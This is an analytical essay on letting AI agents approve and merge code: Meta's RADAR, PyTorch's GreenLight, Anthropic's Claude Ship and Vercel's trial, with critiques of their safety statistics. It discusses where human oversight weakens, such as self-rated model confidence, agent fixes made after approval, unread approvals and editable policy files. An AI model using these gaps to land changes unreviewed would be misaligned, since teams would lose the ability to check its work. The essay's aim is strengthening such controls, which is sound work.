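Meta's Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (RADAR), the system behind the automatic approvals mentioned at the start, approves some changes and "lands" (merges) them. Adams and colleagues report that its rules depend on where a change came from.

| Source of the change | Risk-score limit | Does a model review each change? | Main extra conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed program that makes mechanical edits | None | No | People have approved the program |
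| A program that uses a language model to make edits | P20 | Yes | People have vetted its configuration |
| A runbook for Meta's coding agent | P20, or P50 for runbooks on an approved list | Yes | A clean 60-day record and a daily limit |
| A human author | P5 | Yes | An eligible role and an on-call rotation |

A runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lowest 50%. These are defaults, and Meta's organisations can set their own limits. One organisation has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the score hardly matters and the model reviewer does most of the screening.

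People face a stricter limit than bots, probably because a runbook does one narrow task repeatedly, so Meta can check its history, while a person's next change could be anything.

The model reviewer sorts the edits in a change into categories. Safe edits include added tests, extra logging and refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. Any suspected bug, security weakness or large structural change counts as a risk signal and sends the change to a person. If there are no risk signals, the reviewer must still report confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes at each confidence level turned out to be safe.

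To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, have low rates of reverts and human rejections, and have landed a minimum number of changes. The paper doesn't give this minimum, although it greatly affects how strong the evidence of safety is. Even if a runbook had landed 100 independent changes without an incident, we could conclude only that its incident rate is probably below 3%.

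Daily limits, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, reduce the damage if the record turns out to be misleading. At a 1% failure rate, a runbook making 10 changes a day would make a bad one about every ten days, while one making 2,000 would make about 20 bad ones a day.

After RADAR approves a bot's change, it waits for a set period in which a person can still reject the change. The wait is a useful safeguard only if somebody looks at the change during that time.

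Changes written by people go through two stages. If a change passes the first, its author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it, though the author can still choose to wait for a review. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting rules and anything that needs an additional review.

### How much safer are RADAR's changes?

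RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%), and has handled up to 25,000 a day. The landed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate. This is good evidence that a large company can automate many approvals without an obvious rise in incidents.

RADAR deliberately picks changes that are unlikely to cause harm, so its record isn't evidence that it reviews code 50 times better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then have less than half the average incident rate even before review, and RADAR is much more selective than that. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes RADAR would land to human reviewers instead.

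The paper also calculates the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. A change that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of that 38% landed by another route, the rates among landed changes would be 1.6 times as high, or about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents. Many of them probably landed after human review, so the real correction should be smaller.

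Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded. If so, having a person review those changes would not have helped. But it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed, and the paper does not say how many incidents there were.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be a literal percentage fall, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction 77%. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is possible. But both figures compare different kinds of change, so neither measures how much time RADAR would save on a typical change.

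Meta has also used RADAR's record to relax its rules, moving a risk limit from P25 to P50. The approval rate then rose to 60.31%, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety remained stable, but they acknowledge that other changes may have happened at the same time and report no statistical test of the new limit.

Averages can hide the effect of such threshold tuning. If the safest quarter of changes causes one incident per 100,000 changes and the next quarter causes nine, together they cause five per 100,000. That might still be far below the company's average, even though the newly admitted changes are nine times as risky as the old ones. A team that relaxes a threshold should therefore count incidents separately for the newly admitted changes. It should also do a separate 3/*n* calculation for them, because incident-free changes from below the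 old limit provide little evidence about their risk.

### What GreenLight may approve

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, has adopted a version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer called GreenLight approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

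PyTorch (2026) published the plan for such a system in May, before GreenLight had a name. The plan proposed limiting automatic approval to maintainers who already had approval rights on the files they were changing, because RADAR relies on trusting the author. If GreenLight keeps this limit, it will replace the second reviewer only when the author could have approved the same change from a colleague, and outsiders' pull requests will still need a person's approval. The plan's stated aim is to remove friction from changes that are already easy to review, without lowering PyTorch's standards.

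Meta's results support GreenLight less than they seem to, because RADAR excludes open-source code. PyTorch will need its own record of reverts and missed faults.

People in the project also expect to keep reading code. PyTorch's plan makes authors responsible for every line when they use AI instead of writing code by hand, and its main repository doesn't accept AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed. Yang (2026), in *mergedog*, describes an agent that guides an approved pull request through the automated checks and can fix simple failures, but a person gives the command to merge. That person should look at any fixes, because the agent makes them after the original approval.

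### What Claude Ship may approve

Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster*. It has three agents with different powers. Code Review still comments on pull requests, as it did before. PR Steward pushes fixes for failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments, then explains how to undo them. It can't approve or merge pull requests. Claude Approvals can approve changes that meet a policy the team has written.

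In some set-ups, approving a change also merges it. According to documentation cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can reach the main branch without human involvement if the right policy is in place and GitHub's auto-merge is on. A team that wants to try approvals before automatic merging can leave auto-merge off.

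Help Net Security reports that the policy is a plain-language file in the repository and takes effect once it is on the default branch. A person should have to approve any edit to it, as with the workflow files that set an agent's permissions. GitHub's branch protection can enforce this requirement, whereas Anthropic's *work with github* warns that Claude can lose track of a written instruction.

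Anthropic's main evidence comes from its Claude Code team. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The figures also don't isolate the effect of automatic approval. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company describing Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", and the coding agents may have improved over the same months. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

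### Testing the decision before it counts

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode. The *auto approval* manual for cubic, another review product, describes a similar "shadow" setting, in which the agent comments and shows what it would have approved. The manual recommends rules that always exclude certain paths from automatic approval, such as those for database migrations and infrastructure.

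Vercel, a web-hosting company, describes its three-phase trial in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. An agent first rated the risk of each pull request without affecting the review. After about three weeks of changes to its prompt, its ratings met the company's accuracy targets. The agent then posted its ratings and reasons on every pull request, with a button for engineers to report mistakes. It approved low-risk changes only in the last phase, and high-risk ones still required a person.

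An agent whose risk ratings agree with the company's can sort changes as the company would, but changes rated low-risk may still contain faults. A team that revises a prompt until the results look good should measure its final results on new changes, because the prompt may work unusually well on the changes used to revise it.

A team shouldn't choose the changes for a trial by line count, since even a short change like the shop's edit to its virus scan can be dangerous. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a set of AI reviewers, including one that checks how much damage a change could do and another that checks how easily the team could revert it. All of the reviewers consider what users would see break if the change were wrong. The shop's edit would do badly on potential damage, while a corrected spelling mistake on a help page would do well on both potential damage and ease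 of reverting.

The shop could therefore start with help pages and exclude payments, permissions, uploads, migrations and infrastructure. It might require 300 would-be approvals in shadow mode, spread over many authors and tasks, with human reviewers checking every one and finding no serious fault. The agent could then approve help-page changes. A clean record on help pages would not justify letting it approve changes to payments.

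### Scarce attention or a person on every change

The case for automatic approval is that reviewers can spend the time they save on riskier code. Suppose a team has 100 changes a week, and 60 low-risk ones take five minutes each to review. Automating those 60 frees five hours, or 7.5 minutes for each of the other 40. The benefit depends on whether reviewers use the time that way. Adams and colleagues measured shorter waits but left the longer-term effect on escaped defects to future work.

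Human approval is also a weaker safeguard if people approve changes without reading them. In the evidence discussed earlier, reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they gained experience. This is consistent with approving without reading, but doesn't prove it.

One reason to keep a person in the approval process is accountability. The Taiwanese forum post *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (ryanvale, 2026) distinguishes between the opinion that a change looks sound, the rule that permits a merge, and the person who understands and accepts the risk. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approvals towards a project's required total. In a team of two that requires one approval, a green tick used to mean that the other engineer had looked at the change. If Copilot's approval counts, the tick may no longer mean that, even though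 the team still requires one approval.

There is a case for requiring a named owner who accepts the risk of each change, which is a weaker requirement than having a second person read it. Under PyTorch's rules, experimental code that nobody has read line by line still needs someone to answer for it and review its design. ryanvale would keep a human owner even for low-risk changes that Copilot approves, and would block the merge if anyone pushed more code after the review.

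Engineers learn about each other's work by reviewing it, including routine changes, and this shared knowledge is harder to replace. Adams and colleagues write that the trade-off at Meta is currently favourable because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but that this may shift as RADAR covers more. They refer to a network analysis in support but don't present its results.

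Automatic approval is easiest to defend for changes that are frequent, narrow and easy to undo. A team with thousands of such changes can save a lot of time and quickly collect enough cases to test the agent. A team with ten low-risk changes a week would need 30 weeks to collect 300 cases, and would save less than an hour a week at five minutes per change. It should probably have a person approve every change. Teams of any size should do the same when a mistake could expose customers' data or destroy something they can't restore.

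Even a team that lets an agent approve changes should have people review a random sample of them. If the agent approves 200 changes a week and people review 20, the team collects 300 audited cases in 15 weeks, and its members share some knowledge of the code.

### When to withdraw authority

A team should decide before the trial what will end it. After a serious incident, such as a data leak, it should immediately suspend automatic approval for that kind of change and investigate. For minor failures, it should set a limit, because some will happen by chance. Suppose the team accepts a revert rate of 1% and the agent merges 100 changes a month. If the true rate is 1%, four or more reverts in a month should happen only about 2% of the time, so stopping at four would be reasonable.

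The agent should also return to shadow mode when its model, prompt or threshold changes. It should do the same after a failed rollback, even if the original change did little damage, because the team granted the authority on the assumption that mistakes could be undone.

RADAR lets Meta withdraw authority from one source of changes without stopping the others. If two runbooks make identical edits, Adams and colleagues note, RADAR can block the one with a history of reverts and let the other continue. An incident disqualifies a runbook until it has gone 60 days without another, and Meta can also bar a runbook permanently.

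A new clean record isn't enough to restore an agent's authority if nobody has found the cause of the failure. An agent that fails on 2% of its changes will still eventually produce 300 clean changes in a row, after about 21,000 changes on average, or about 11 days at 2,000 changes a day. The team should fix the cause, decide how many clean changes in a row to require, and only then start a new count.

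A team can withdraw an agent's authority by turning off its approvals and keeping its comments, instead of removing the agent as many projects have done. The team also has to restore the rule that requires a human approval and check any open pull requests the agent has already approved, because auto-merge could still merge them.
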